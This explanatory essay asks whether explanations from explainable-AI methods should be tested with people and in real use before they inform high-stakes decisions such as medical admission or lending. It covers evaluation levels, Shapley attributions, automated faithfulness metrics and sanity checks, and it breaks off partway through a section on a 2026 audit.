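# Should AI explanations be tested with people, and in real use, before they inform high-stakes decisions?

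## AI explanations and the three ways of testing them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. An explanation is the information a person sees for that purpose. A doctor may get a patient's risk score along with the few measurements that raised it, and a bank's credit officer may get something similar for a loan applicant. Researchers have devised dozens of ways to compute such explanations, but they know much less about whether the explanations help the doctor or the credit officer make better decisions.

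The question matters most for high-stakes decisions, where a mistake can do grave harm. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) gives the example of child-welfare screening. A caseworker who investigates a false report can leave a family with lasting trauma, and one who dismisses a true report may leave a child with an abuser. Medical diagnosis, lending and fraud review also carry risks in both directions. A fraud analyst, for example, can freeze an honest customer's money or let a theft go through. Because either kind of error hurts somebody, the person deciding has to know when to follow the model and when to overrule it.

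Many AI systems do not need explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the paper that set out the three ways of testing, gives postal-code sorting and online ad selection as examples. Mistakes in these systems do little harm, or long use has shown that the systems work. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when designers cannot specify everything they want from a system. A lender wants a fair model but cannot put all of fairness into a formula, and a hospital cannot list every situation in which a diagnostic model might fail. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice what the designers left out.

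The person using an explanation may be the professional making the decision, the person it affects, the developer who built the model or an auditor checking it. They want different things, so an explanation that works well for one may not help another. A doctor at the bedside has minutes, while an auditor looking for discrimination may have days. A refused applicant mostly wants to know how to get accepted next time. In *Position*, a paper on the weak foundations of XAI research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can act on an explanation by changing the training data, whereas a medical expert who spots the same fault may have no authority to retrain the model.

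### What an explanation can look like

The most common kind of AI explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input to the model a share of the credit for the output. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of 34 researchers and practitioners had used it in a recent project, and together they named 16 techniques. The two best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many altered copies of the case being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula that approximates the model's behaviour on similar cases. The weights in the formula are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns credit using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

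Attributions for images usually appear as heat maps, which colour the parts of the image, such as areas of an X-ray, that most influenced the result. Developers can colour words in a text or stretches of a heart trace in the same way.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had made two fewer late payments. Example-based explanations show similar earlier cases, such as three past patients with similar scans and their outcomes. Language models can also write out reasons in prose, including the step-by-step text, known as chain of thought, that a model generates before its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that such prose can sound coherent without reflecting how the model behaves.

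All of these are typically post-hoc explanations, which software computes after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes several. A falling rule list is a short series of if-then rules that the user checks in order, with the risk dropping at each step. A risk score adds up a few whole-number points. A generalised additive model draws one curve per input and sums the values, so anyone can look up how much age or blood pressure contributes.

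In a well-known example from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model, extended with a few pairs of inputs, to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. They wanted to predict each patient's risk of death so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model's curve for asthma went in the wrong direction, since patients with asthma appeared to be at *lower* risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

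In a 1990s project, a rule-based model had revealed the same pattern, and the team gave up its more accurate neural network because nobody could tell what similar patterns it contained. With the additive model, an expert can see the asthma term and delete or redraw it. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that deleting the term does not fix the real fault, which is that the model estimated who dies under the usual hospital care while its users were asking a different question. This criticism seems right, and it applies to explanations generally, because a person can read every term of a model correctly and still overlook that it was built to answer another question.

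### One attribution worked through

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. With no information about her, the estimate is the average, 10%. It is 14% given only her income, 30% given only her late payments, and 40% given both. The attribution has to divide the rise from 10% to 40%, which is 30 percentage points, between the two facts.

The amount each fact adds depends on the order in which the facts are added. The Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, averages each fact's contribution over every possible order.

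| Order | Income adds | Late payments add | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 points (10 to 14) | 26 points (14 to 40) | 30 points |
| Late payments first | 10 points (30 to 40) | 20 points (10 to 30) | 30 points |
| Average | 7 points | 23 points | 30 points |

So the credit officer sees "income +7, late payments +23". On its own, income adds 4 points, and late payments add 20. The other 6 points arise only when the two are combined, and the rule splits them evenly.

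With *n* inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

where the sum runs over all *n*! possible orders, S is the set of inputs that come before input *i* in a given order, and *v*(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The pneumonia data contain 46 facts per patient, which makes for a number of orders 58 digits long, so in practice software uses shortcuts and approximations.

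The calculation leaves out most of what the credit officer would like to know. For example, she cannot learn from it whether 40% is right, because it takes the model's output as given and would divide a badly mistaken 40% in the same way.

The explanation also doesn't show the applicant what to do. If the bank withdrew the income figure, the estimate would fall by 10 points, from 40 to 30. The 7 in the explanation is an average of that change and another one, and doesn't correspond to any change she could make. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker example, in which a score rises with some input up to a peak and then falls. A person exactly at the peak gets a large positive attribution for that input and naturally concludes that more of it would help, but acting on that would lower her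 score. A counterfactual at least directly addresses the applicant's question about what to do.

The numbers also depend on what the applicant is compared with, which the display may not show. If the bank had compared this applicant with previously approved customers, whose average risk was 5%, there would have been 35 points to divide. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method involves such choices and that anyone publishing attributions should state the choices they made. They add that most attributions describe only association. Late payments, for example, may accompany default in the data without causing it.

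Even exact Shapley values can credit the wrong inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contains constructed cases in which an input irrelevant to the prediction gets some of the credit and a relevant one gets none. These cases don't show how often this happens with the models that banks and hospitals use.

### Three levels of evaluation

A doctor deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient might use a model that predicts the patient's risk of death and explains its prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which a researcher could test that explanation, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

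Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task. For example, doctors who treat pneumonia decide which patients to admit, and researchers measure how good those decisions are. A sound test also needs a comparison group of doctors who see the model's risk estimate without the explanation. Otherwise, researchers could credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the estimate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) includes a study in which people did no significantly better with individual explanations than with the model's confidence scores alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the computed explanation with one that a human colleague would give. They accept a shortened task at this level, as long as the participants are still experts in the field.

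Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Volunteers without medical training might look at a patient's data and the explanation, then guess whether the model rated the patient as high or low risk. Researchers call this forward simulation. It tests whether people understand how the model behaves, so the patient's actual outcome doesn't matter. Other versions ask participants to pick the better of two explanations, or to work out what would have to change for the model to give a different result. Such volunteers are cheaper than doctors and far easier to find.

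Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score, for example by blanking out the measurements that the explanation ranks highest and recording how much the predicted risk changes. If the risk barely changes, those measurements probably had little effect on the prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate for types of explanation that have already passed a test with people, but they also accept the scores when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

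Most research stays at this last level. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test how well explanations match the model, and 11% included a study with users. The classification is rough (it agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of 25), but its errors are too few to close a gap that large. The count excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies. Application-grounded tests are rare in language processing because they take a long time and each covers only one application, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

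### Faithfulness, usefulness and over-reliance

Automated scores are mostly meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. This is different from usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps a particular person do a particular job, such as catching a wrong prediction or admitting the right patient.

The asthma pattern shows that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead the person using it. An explanation that lists asthma as lowering the risk would be faithful, since that is how the model arrived at its figure. A developer could use it to find the flaw, but a tired doctor who took it for medical knowledge might send home a patient who belongs in intensive care. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a milder case, in which a heat map correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't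 help her with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on models that people could read directly, which leaves little doubt about faithfulness. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a sizeable mistake. The experimenters suspected information overload.

An explanation can also be useful without being fully faithful to the model. For example, a written explanation might mention a patient's kidney values even though they played no part in the model's estimate. If the doctor checks them, finds a problem and admits the patient, the false explanation has led her to a better decision. That is mostly luck, and the same explanation would mislead her about when to trust the model.

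Small inaccuracies in an explanation may matter less than expected. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighted sections and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The highlighting overlapped with what the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study did not show that there was no difference. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted well.

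Users may like an explanation that is not useful to them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a chess-teaching assistant to argue that most explanations raise users' satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. Some experiments therefore include a placebo explanation, which is random or irrelevant, to test whether the content matters or any explanation would have the same effect.

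The most worrying failure of an explanation is causing over-reliance, also called automation bias, where people accept the model's advice when it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a finding that explanations built from rules and from examples were both persuasive and often made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong. Neither type significantly improved people's performance. However, Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting advice that is right. To tell how an explanation affects reliance, an experiment has to include enough cases where the model is wrong. If the pneumonia model were right about every patient in the test, a doctor who agreed with it without looking would get a perfect result.

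## The argument for testing with people and then in the application

The argument for testing explanations with people, and then in the application, has four steps:

1. People need explanations where nobody can fully specify what the model should achieve.
2. In those settings, an explanation is worth whatever it helps people do.
3. Nobody can tell what people will do with an explanation just by looking at it.
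4. Somebody therefore has to measure the effect, first on a cheap simplified task and then on the real one.

### Goals that nobody can fully specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the word "incompleteness" for the gap between what designers want and what they managed to write down. It differs from uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the position of a missile being tracked, which engineers can quantify and reason with. They can't do this for a consideration they forgot. One of the paper's examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Goals can also conflict, as privacy and accurate prediction sometimes do, and then people may have to settle the trade-off case by case.

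Incompleteness is a good account of why a doctor or a lender would want an explanation, but a refused loan applicant would want one even if the bank had specified its goal perfectly. Explanations are also not the only way to find a gap. A hospital could look for the asthma problem by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group of patients, if it thought to check asthmatics.

Incompleteness also makes testing harder. If a hospital can't list everything it wants from a pneumonia model, it can't list everything to score when doctors use the model. A trial that counts correct admissions will miss other benefits and harms. Researchers can partly solve this by planting a known fault, such as the asthma pattern, and recording how many doctors notice it with and without the explanation. The result would apply to faults of that kind, but researchers would be guessing whether doctors would notice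 a fault nobody had imagined.

### Where the value comes from

Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable only if their users can understand and act on them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Showing that an explanation led to such an action requires a comparison group that sees the model's output without an explanation, called a score-only arm.

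Some explanations have value without being tested with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, mention research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries. Specialists can check a proposed scientific principle directly, so a broad test of whether people understand the explanation is probably unnecessary.

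Explanations can also help developers improve a model, and that improvement can be measured directly. Orgad and colleagues describe methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. In one robot-learning project, researchers used such a method to find harmful demonstrations in the training data and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. The robot's performance is evidence that the method helped, so a user study would add little. The argument for testing with people is strongest when the benefit depends on someone's judgement, such as that of a doctor, a credit officer or a fraud analyst.

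### Why looking at the explanation is not enough

Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, because sending one doesn't show that anyone received and understood it. People regularly misread short texts in their own language, yet developers often treat a method as clear because its explanations are short or in plain language. Experts who helped build a method aren't reliable judges of it either. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such experts greatly overestimated how well they understood it.

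Measuring how well people perform gives more direct evidence. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) summarises a research group's own user studies. In those studies, popular general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance on the practical tasks that had motivated the methods, although their developers presumably thought they would help. Orgad and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that explanations do not reliably improve performance.

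Asking users whether an explanation helped is easier than measuring their decisions, but the answers are hard to trust. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said explanations had helped significantly and 11 said they had helped moderately. Fifteen of the 34 also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People with good experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

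Researchers may eventually be able to predict some of these effects. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with real tasks as its rows and explanation methods as its columns. Each cell records how well people performed on that task with that method. With enough cells filled in, software could estimate how well a method would work on a new task, much as a film service estimates what a customer will like. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a narrower approach, an automated score that researchers have checked against people's performance on one task. Researchers would have to run many tests before either approach could spare developers some later ones.

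### From the cheap test to the real task

Starting with a simplified task lets volunteers rule out hopeless explanations before doctors spend time on them. This only works if results on the simplified task predict results on the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list this as an open problem, because researchers don't know which features of the real task the simplified version has to keep. They suspect, for example, that experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model that confirms facts they already know. Volunteers without that knowledge might reject explanations that doctors would find useful, or approve ones they would find empty.

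The case for measuring the effect is therefore stronger than for measuring it in this order. A simplified test is a sensible filter when it keeps the parts of the job that matter, such as time pressure. If nobody knows which parts matter, a trial with a few real users may be a better start.

Suh and colleagues support the final step with a comparison to medicine. A drug company would not sell a new drug on the strength of biological theory, simulations and trials in mice, so they ask why developers may release explanations that affect high-risk decisions without testing them on users. The comparison is fair about the need for evidence but less helpful about what to do until the tests are done. A hospital that withholds an untested explanation may still show its doctors the model's score alone, and nobody has shown that this is always safer. Including a trial arm in which doctors see only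 the score would help to answer that too.

### What the 2017 paper asks for

Doshi-Velez and Kim require less than the four-step argument does. Their main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. If a paper presents an explanation for a particular application, its authors should test the explanation there or with people on a closely related task. If a paper only improves a type of model by a formal definition of interpretability, automated scores are the right test, though preferably the type has already passed a test with people.

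The paper treats the three levels of evaluation as options with different costs and recommends that results at each level inform the others. It calls application-grounded evaluation the best way to show that a system works when a researcher has a concrete application in mind. But it does not require every explanation to pass through the levels in order, and it sets no test that a hospital or bank must complete before using an explanation.

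### Research norm, deployment condition or legal condition

"Explanations should be tested" can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of support.

As a norm for research papers, the testing requirement means authors shouldn't claim an explanation helps people unless they have tested it with people. This is easy to accept because a researcher who can't afford a study can still publish the method and make a smaller claim for it.

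If testing is a condition for responsible deployment, an organisation shouldn't let explanations inform high-stakes decisions until the intended users have tried them in their real work. Defending this version of the claim requires showing that untested explanations fail or do harm often enough to justify the cost and delay of a trial. The drug comparison is an argument for this version, although Suh and colleagues' data are about research papers.

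A legal condition would go further and forbid the use of untested explanations. Lawmakers would then also need to define passing in a way that an inspector could check, and the definition would have to work for both a heat map on a scan and a list of reasons beside a loan application. Someone can consistently believe that every bank should test its explanations and that a law requiring this would be a mistake, perhaps because banks would design the easiest test they could.

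### How often researchers test explanations

Research surveys differ widely on how often researchers run such tests. Suh and colleagues searched the field by keyword, while Moshkovitz and colleagues classified papers from three large conferences. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on cancer scans. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed only papers with user studies.

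| Survey | Papers covered | Papers that tested explanations with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | 128 (0.7%) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 machine-learning conference papers | 11% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer-imaging studies | at least 104 (28%), by experts or users |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 papers with user studies | all, by selection |

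The 0.7% figure needs the most careful reading. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI". They kept only the 253 in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested the explanation with people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

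The other 18,001 papers are counted as untested in the percentage, although the team did not review them. The search terms also leave out "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of test, so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 30 radiologists" would not match on those words. The search would also miss papers that describe the test only in the main text, or that write about "participants" or "clinicians" instead of users.

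Other counts confirm that it missed many papers. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers, nearly five times the 128. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) included "user study" among its search terms and counted 220 papers up to July 2022. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies on saliency maps (a kind of heat map) alone. The count depends on the criteria for keeping a paper as well as the search terms, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) kept only 97 core papers.

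Many of the 18,254 papers may never have needed a user study. A paper that applies a standard method to a new dataset can mention explainable AI in its abstract without claiming that the method helps anyone make a decision. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their broad set could be narrower, though they expect that research on scientific discovery makes up only a small part of it.

Even with a corrected count, the share of papers that test explanations with people is small. Dividing Pičulin and colleagues' 607 papers by the 18,254 gives about 3%, though this is only a rough check because the two sets come from different searches. Suh and colleagues point out that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users. Together with the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues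 found, this suggests that roughly a tenth to a fifth of papers at such conferences include a test with people. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, Suh says her team had expected 30% or 40%.

Readers may still learn little from a paper that includes a test. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations consisted mainly of asking people whether they found the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies had serious design weaknesses, such as having no baseline for comparison.

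In the cancer-imaging review, which covers one high-stakes field, 178 of the 371 studies (48%) reported no validation of the explanation, not even an automated score. Experts or users evaluated the explanation in 104 studies, and 74 used a mixture of methods, with some overlap between the categories. The label "expert or user-based" could cover both a radiologist who remarks that a heat map looks sensible and one who makes better diagnoses with it. Only 45 studies reported building the model into a decision support system, so most of these explanations were probably far from being used in patient care.

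Less is known about systems in actual use. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Of the 717 for radiology, 33 had been tested prospectively, on new cases as they came in, and 56 had been tested with a human in the loop. These figures cover whole devices, with or without explanations, but if a device has not been tested with doctors, any explanations it gives can hardly have been either.

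Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey also covers recent projects, and only 4 of the 34 respondents had run a user study. Eight either hadn't checked whether the explanation was faithful to the model or had assumed it was. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because it had rigorous research behind it. The sample is small and doesn't represent industry, but the results fit the pattern in the papers.

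### The 2026 position papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues, writing for the International Conference on Machine Learning, want researchers to spend less effort on new explanation methods and more on working out what explanations are for. By their count, 77% of the 617 papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. To the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error before theory caught up, they reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions improve on shared benchmarks. They argue that explainability research has no such signal. This is a good reply, and it also supports testing with people, because better human decisions would provide one.

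Their checklist for papers includes whether researchers tested the explanation with people in its intended setting. Where that is impossible, they accept an automated score validated for the task. They don't call for a pause on new methods, and they exempt research on the internal workings of models when its main goal is scientific understanding.

Orgad and colleagues would judge research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. For explanations aimed at users, they call for experiments that measure whether people decide better or faster, or rely on the model more sensibly. They also object to comparing explanation methods only with one another, because an explanation adds nothing if a plain prompt or ordinary retraining fixes the developer's problem equally well.

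They do not expect every paper to pass this standard. They agree with David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. But they want the field to keep track of practical results.

Both papers are mainly about how to do and judge research, so they support testing as a research norm but leave open whether it should be a condition of deployment. Their allowance for basic science is reasonable, but it should depend on how people use a result rather than where it came from. A scientist studying how a network represents tumours doesn't need to recruit radiologists, but a company that shows a radiologist the same findings as reasons to trust a diagnosis is making a claim about her decisions and should test it.

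## What automated scores can and cannot show

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes Quantus, a software toolkit with more than 30 automated scores for explanations. Some measure whether an explanation identifies the inputs that drive the model's output. Others measure whether it stays stable when the input barely changes, or whether it is short enough to take in.

### Removing inputs and watching the output

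A deletion test removes inputs one by one, starting with the input the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a version for images, which removes pixels in order of importance and plots the model's confidence in its answer against the share of pixels removed. A steep drop means the highlighted pixels affected the model's output. The score is the area under the curve, so lower is better. An insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

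The loan applicant with attributions of +7 for income and +23 for late payments is a small example. The model estimated her risk at 40% given both facts, 30% given only late payments, 14% given only income and 10% given neither. With so few steps, a plain average can replace the area.

| Ranked first | Risk after each deletion | Average (lower is better) | Risk after each insertion | Average (higher is better) |
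|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 14%, 10% | 12% | 30%, 40% | 35% |
| Income | 30%, 10% | 20% | 14%, 40% | 27% |

An explanation that ranks late payments first does better on both tests.

For tabular data such as loan files, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, track the model's uncertainty as inputs disappear:

deletion score = 1 − (1/*d*) × Σ [*H*(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − *H*(x⁽⁰⁾)] / [*H*(x⁽ᵈ⁾) − *H*(x⁽⁰⁾)]

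Here *d* is the number of inputs, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the case without its *k* top-ranked inputs, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *d*. *H* is the model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when the model assigns both outcomes equal probability. Each fraction is the share of the total rise in uncertainty reached by step *k*. If three removals bring the rise to 80%, 90% and 100%, the average is 90% and the score is 0.10. If they bring it to 10%, 30% and 100%, the score is 0.53, which is much worse.

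Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to replace it with something, such as a grey patch or an average income. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that this may introduce error, because the model wasn't trained on images with missing or replaced pixels. The output may drop because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not those pixels mattered. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) adds that the test favours explanation methods that use the same replacement value in their own calculations.

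Deletion and insertion scores also depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. For example, "income +7, late payments +23" and "income +14, late payments +16" get identical scores, although a credit officer would read them quite differently.

### Stability and brevity

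A fraud analyst would reasonably distrust an explanation that changed completely when a payment went from €100 to €101. Perturbation sensitivity measures this kind of instability:

sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖₂ / (|*f*(x + ε) − *f*(x)| + δ)

The numerator is the distance between the attributions before and after a small change ε to the input. To get it, the software squares the change in each attribution, adds the squares and takes the square root. The denominator is the change in the model's output *f*, plus a tiny number δ that prevents division by zero. A lower score means a steadier explanation.

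Suppose a slightly lower income raises the applicant's risk from 40% to 41%. If her attributions move from (7, 23) to (8, 23), the distance is 1 and the sensitivity is about 1. If they move to (20, 11) instead, the sensitivity is nearly 18.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also use almost the same fraction for pairs of cases on opposite sides of the model's decision threshold. They call this contrastivity and count a *higher* value as better, because the reasons for refusing a loan should differ from the reasons for granting one. A method whose explanations change a lot with any change in the input can therefore score badly on sensitivity and well on contrastivity.

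Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates the credit on a few inputs:

sparsity = ‖φ‖₁ / ‖φ‖₂

The top is the sum of the attributions, ignoring minus signs. The bottom is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Attributions | Sum (L1) | Root of summed squares (L2) | L1/L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.71 |

The credits in both explanations add up to the same total, but the first has the lower ratio and so counts as more selective. With three inputs, the ratio ranges from 1, when one input gets all the credit, to about 1.73, when all three get equal shares. Researchers often assume that a more selective explanation is easier for the reader. But the formula includes no information about the reader, and it would give the same 1.30 if the 0.6 had gone to the wrong input.

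### Rejecting a bad explanation cheaply

The best argument for automated tests is that they can expose a worthless explanation before anyone recruits volunteers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to do this for image heat maps.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

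Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. A doctor looking at one of them would have had no way to tell that the method had failed. Using CT scans as an example, Adebayo and colleagues point out that a heat map can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis if the map stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

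*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the checks can also wrongly reject a saliency method, because whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two further problems. Random noise gets an excellent score because no two patches of noise look alike. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones working as before. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the whole network will still ignore it after the upper layers are randomised, so a faithful heat map should look the same there. Guided Backpropagation also clearly beat several gradient methods when they covered up parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.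 They conclude that the checks should not be used to rank methods or as the only reason for dropping one.

These criticisms weaken the checks without making them useless. A developer who wants to debug a network still has good reason to reject a heat map that would look the same if the network had learned nothing. But she should run the check on a task like her own and give little weight to a partial resemblance between the maps.

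More recently, researchers have applied the same idea to the scores themselves. They tested sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers hope people can interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these tools to language models with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the scores are this close, they are little evidence of the quality of either version.

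### When the scores disagree

Two scores meant to measure faithfulness can favour different explanations. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied how finely a heat map divided the image. Sharper maps scored better on deletion, while more spread-out maps scored better on insertion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a different pattern in tabular data, where the most concentrated attributions had the best insertion score.

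*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, compared how a set of faithfulness scores ranked the same methods. Two of the scores did not correlate with any of the others. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examined a model whose heat maps overlapped better with the regions people had marked as relevant. Insertion, deletion and a third score gave conflicting results on whether it was better than the comparison model.

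Some of this disagreement is legitimate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the general requirement to reflect the model's behaviour leaves open what exactly the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. Two scores based on different choices may both be right about what they measure. But a developer with 30 scores available can usually find one that favours her method.

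### Do the scores predict people's reactions?

Even if every score agreed, a hospital or bank would still want to know whether a better score means a more useful explanation. The evidence so far mostly suggests that it does not.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 volunteers judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. For two kinds of heat map, they compared the volunteers' accuracy with three scores based on whether a map falls on the object in question. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This analysis used only images the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors. GradCAM, one of the two kinds, had passed the 2018 sanity checks, yet volunteers who saw its maps were about as accurate overall as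 those who saw only the classifier's confidence.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven automated scores for 85 counterfactual explanations with ratings from 167 people. Across all 85, only one score correlated significantly with the overall ratings, at 0.31. That score measures whether the altered case is closer to its new class than to any other.

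Sparsity, the number of inputs a counterfactual changes, related to people's preferences differently depending on the topic. When the model sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, people seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes. For predictions of obesity level, they preferred fuller explanations, and for heart disease the researchers found no significant pattern. Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 possible combinations of the scores, but even the best prediction models explained little of the variation in ratings.

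With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. That is enough to show that none of these scores can replace asking people, but weaker correlations could exist. The participants also rated the explanations without using them to make decisions.

Two studies had better results with scores designed for a particular job. In *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022), users gave higher ratings on every dimension to explanations of film recommendations that did well on a new automated score. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) proposed scores that tracked how often users accepted wrong answers, which the standard scores did not. In both cases, the researchers knew this because they had also run a study with users.

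### The 2026 audit of Shapley explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tested the question with people making risk decisions. Their audit compared eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in what they give the model in place of a missing fact. It used five datasets, covering maternal health, German loan applicants, home-equity credit, personal income and Feedzai's own card payments. The team trained two predictive models on each dataset, both of types common in industry.

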